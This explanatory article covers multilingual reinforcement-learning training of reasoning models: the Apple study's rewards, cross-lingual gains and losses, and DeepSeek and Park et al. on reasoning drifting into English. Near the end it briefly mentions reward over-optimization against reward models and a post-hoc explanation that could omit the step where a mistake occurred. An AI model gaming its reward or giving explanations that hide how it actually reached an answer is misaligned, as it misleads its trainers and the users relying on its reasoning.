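A correct answer earned 1 point, plus ½ for following the required format and ½ for reasoning in the right language. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if its format and language were right. Apple tested two versions of the language reward, one for reasoning in English and one for reasoning in the language of the prompt.

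In an invented example, a model writes four answers to a Swahili problem, all in the right format, and the language reward is for Swahili. A correct answer with Swahili reasoning earns 2.0, a correct answer with English reasoning earns 1.5, and two wrong answers earn 0, for an average of 0.875. Apple's version of GRPO subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1.125 for the correct answer with Swahili reasoning, 0.625 for the correct one with English reasoning and −0.875 for each wrong answer. Training makes both correct answers more likely, including the one with English reasoning.

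Now suppose all four answers are correct but only one reasons in Swahili. The average reward rises to 1.625, so the answer with Swahili reasoning has an advantage of 0.375 and the others have −0.125 each. The language reward therefore discourages English reasoning only when most of the model's answers are already correct.

The reward also can't teach a language the model never uses, because GRPO only reinforces what the model writes. Apple therefore rewarded native-language reasoning only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning was in that language. For most of the finished Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language other than English that qualified.

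### How far did the gains spread?

The table shows the average improvement of the nine models on new problems of the kinds they had trained on, with the reward for English reasoning.

| Improvement in accuracy (points) | French | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the same language | 25.6 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| Trained in the best other language | 24.6 (Spanish) | 22.6 (Russian) | 24.6 (Chinese) | 25.6 (Telugu) | 23.1 (Bengali) | 20.5 (Telugu) |
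| Trained in English | 21.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Trained in all eleven languages | 23.2 | 23.1 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

For French, training in Spanish was almost as good as training in French. For Swahili, training in any other language was much worse than training in Swahili. Training in all eleven languages was little better for Swahili than training in Telugu alone, probably because only about one problem in eleven was in Swahili.

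Averaged over the nine models, English was not the best source for any of the other ten languages, and it was the worst for Swahili. This matters because developers usually start with English.

Swahili's large gain is partly due to its low starting point. Before training, the models solved an average of about 17% of the problems in Swahili and 35% in English. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili figure to about 49%, while training in English raised it to only 34%. The 49% is still below the 60% that the models reached in English after training in English.

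The models in the table received problems in Swahili but got the language reward for reasoning in English. Their improvement therefore shows that they got better at solving problems stated in Swahili, not that they learned to reason in Swahili.

Accuracy in Italian and Korean, which were not among the training languages, rose by 24.2 and 26.6 points after training on the mixture. Average gains were smaller on kinds of task absent from training, at about 5 to 11 points, and training in the language being tested was no longer reliably best. For example, accuracy in French rose by 8.7 points after training in French and 9.4 after training in Thai. Apple ran each configuration only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

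### English reasoning against native-language reasoning

Both versions of the language reward worked. In the languages used for training, the models rewarded for reasoning in English did so in 90.7% of their answers, and those rewarded for reasoning in the native language did so in 94.9%.

On languages seen in training, rewarding reasoning in English gave accuracy 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model, than rewarding reasoning in the user's language. The advantage was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili and smaller in French, Chinese, Japanese and German. Earlier studies, which did little or no training in the languages they tested, found that making models reason in the user's language lowered accuracy by ten points or more. Sustained training apparently removes much of that loss.

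The average excludes the hardest cases, because Apple did not try native-language rewards on models that almost never reasoned in the language to begin with. It also hides large differences between models. With the smallest Gemma model, English reasoning scored more than ten points higher on easy math after training in Spanish, Thai or Swahili.

When Apple tested models trained to reason in one language on prompts in other languages, the models reasoned in their training language 51% of the time and in the language of the prompt 35% of the time. For example, a model trained to reason in Thai might reason in Thai before answering an Italian question. Models trained on all eleven languages reasoned in the language of the prompt, even when they had not been trained on that language.

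### When training in one language does damage elsewhere

The average gains hide some severe losses, most clearly in the finished Qwen3 models. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter version after training with the reward for English reasoning. The first three columns of results are averages over all the languages tested. The last column covers puzzles about English words, such as anagrams and spelling backwards, with instructions in English.

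| Change in accuracy (points), by training language | New problems of the trained kinds | Easy math | Hard math | English word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +8.5 | +0.5 | −4.2 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +8.5 | +0.8 | −27.9 | +5.5 |
| Swahili | +4.5 | +1.5 | −25.5 | −19.2 |
| All eleven | +9.2 | +0.7 | −22.4 | +4.5 |

After training in Russian, the model solved only about 3% of the hard math problems in English, down from 39.1% before training. A developer who tested only puzzles and easy math would have missed this loss, because training in Russian looks as good as training in English in the first two columns.

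Training in Swahili also lowered the model's accuracy on English word puzzles from 65.4% to 46.2%. On the same puzzles with Swahili instructions, accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Training in Telugu similarly lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with English instructions and raised it by 7.6 points with Telugu instructions.

Including English problems in the training data somewhat reduced the losses in hard math. After training in English alone, the three finished Qwen3 models lost between 2 and 4 points on average. Training on a mixture of languages, with a smaller share of English, moderately reduced the loss for the 8-billion-parameter model, which still lost 8.9 points, and barely reduced it for the 4-billion-parameter model.

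These models already scored well enough before this training that their scores could fall a lot. When tested in the language of training, the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from about 39% to 25% on hard math, while its pretrained counterpart rose from 4% to 21%, so the same training left the two at similar levels. A KL penalty might have limited the losses, though the researchers note that it could also have limited the gains.

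The choice of reasoning language can also reduce accuracy. When SmolLM3 was trained on Chinese problems, its accuracy on hard math rose by an average of 1.1 points when it was rewarded for reasoning in English and fell by an average of 6.1 points when it was rewarded for reasoning in Chinese. Even on hard problems in Chinese, the version that reasoned in English improved more, gaining 9.4 points compared with 2.0 for the version that reasoned in Chinese.

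### Why reasoning drifts towards English

If a reward depends only on correctness, the model can reason in any language. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using GRPO without prior SFT. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded correct final answers and a simple format. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read.

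Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, was trained further to fix this, but only Chinese and English were priorities. Guo and colleagues warn that it may still reason and even reply in English when the question is in some other language. They suggest this is because the pretrained model learned mainly from Chinese and English text.

In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the drift in more languages. They used GPT-4o to translate grade-school math problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, then trained three small models with GRPO in each language separately. The table shows some of the results.

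| Model and training language | Accuracy before → after (%) | Words in the training language before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |

Llama almost completely stopped using Ukrainian, although every problem it trained on was in Ukrainian. This happened between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. The third model, OLMo 2, had learned mainly from English text and switched to English for all five languages.

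Rewarding correct answers can shift a model's reasoning into English, as an invented example shows. A model solves 50% of problems when it reasons in Ukrainian and 80% when it reasons in English, and at first it reasons in English 10% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.53. Reasoning in English earns 0.27 more than this on average, and reasoning in Ukrainian earns 0.03 less. Training therefore makes English reasoning more likely, and as the model uses it more often, training reinforces it further.

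Models can also improve without drifting into another language. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English. The language abandoned also depended on the model, since Qwen kept writing in Ukrainian but abandoned Thai.

Harder problems make the drift more likely. After 2,000 steps on grade-school problems in Korean, 94.0% of the words in Qwen's reasoning on such problems were still Korean. When Park and colleagues added harder problems to the training, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on a more difficult math test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, but only 2.1% of the reasoning on that test was in Korean. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related weakness in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning and answers stayed in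 the right language in English and Chinese, but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek's remedy was a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the company's paper, the reward slightly reduced the model's performance but made its reasoning easier to read.

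DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others, whereas Apple gave its language reward only to correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1, DeepSeek's formula gives a wrong answer entirely in the target language the same total as a correct answer entirely in another language, while Apple's rule gives the wrong answer nothing.

Park and colleagues tried a language-consistency reward on Llama in Ukrainian. It almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy rose less. They also tried training on four languages at once and making the sampling less random, so that the model would happen to reason in English less often.

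| Llama 3.2 3B, tested in Ukrainian | Accuracy, grade-school math (%) | Ukrainian words (%) | Accuracy, harder math (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 | 78.3 |
| Trained in Ukrainian | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
| Trained in Ukrainian, less random sampling | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| Trained in Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 | 77.5 |

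On grade-school problems, the models that kept to Ukrainian still achieved more than half of the gain. On harder problems, they achieved almost none of it, and the model trained on four languages did worse than before training. For this model, improving on harder problems depended on switching to English.

This loss is larger than the 1.3 to 4.1 points in Apple's study. The two results are not directly comparable, because Apple explicitly rewarded reasoning in each language, matched the difficulty to the model's ability in that language, and averaged its figures over many languages and models.

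### Accuracy or reasoning the user can read?

A parent who asks about the dose of a medicine may want to see how the assistant reached 180 milligrams. If they read Swahili but not English, they can notice that the assistant used the wrong weight only when the reasoning is in Swahili. Otherwise they have to trust the result. For a student who wants to learn how to solve the problem, the steps matter more than the answer.

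But a parent also needs the right number, and giving up English reasoning is likely to reduce accuracy more in Swahili than in French or German. The people who most need a model to reason in their own language may therefore lose the most accuracy when it does.

Park and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model reasons internally and then writes a short explanation in the user's language. This would suit the parent if the explanation matches how the model reached its answer. An explanation written afterwards could leave out the step where the mistake occurred.

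### What applies to preference-based rewards?

Apple did not study reward models or open-ended requests, so we can apply its results to RLHF only by inference.

The broad spread of gains across languages probably carries over to RLHF. Dang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with preference rewards and RLOO, and they also found that training on English alone transferred less well than training on a mixture of languages. The warning about averages also applies.

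The same drift could occur with a reward model, because GRPO reinforces whichever language gets more reward. With an automatic check, English gets more reward if the model solves more problems in it. A reward model could have the same effect if it scores equally good answers higher in one language than in another, and this could change the language of the reply as well as the reasoning.

The 32-point gain from training in Swahili is much less likely to carry over, because it depended on a reward that was about as accurate in Swahili as in English. With a reward model that is inaccurate in Swahili, training directly in Swahili could help much less or even do harm.

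A training length that works with automatic checks may also be too long with a reward model. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement-learning stage because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training against a reward model could lead to reward over-optimization. Apple's 500 steps without a KL penalty would therefore be riskier with a reward model than with an automatic check.

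It is also unclear whether reasoning in English would help with requests that depend on the target language. The answer to a math problem is the same in German and English, but a message to Ms Weber has to use the formal *Sie*. Researchers could test this by having German speakers compare messages that a model wrote after reasoning in each language.
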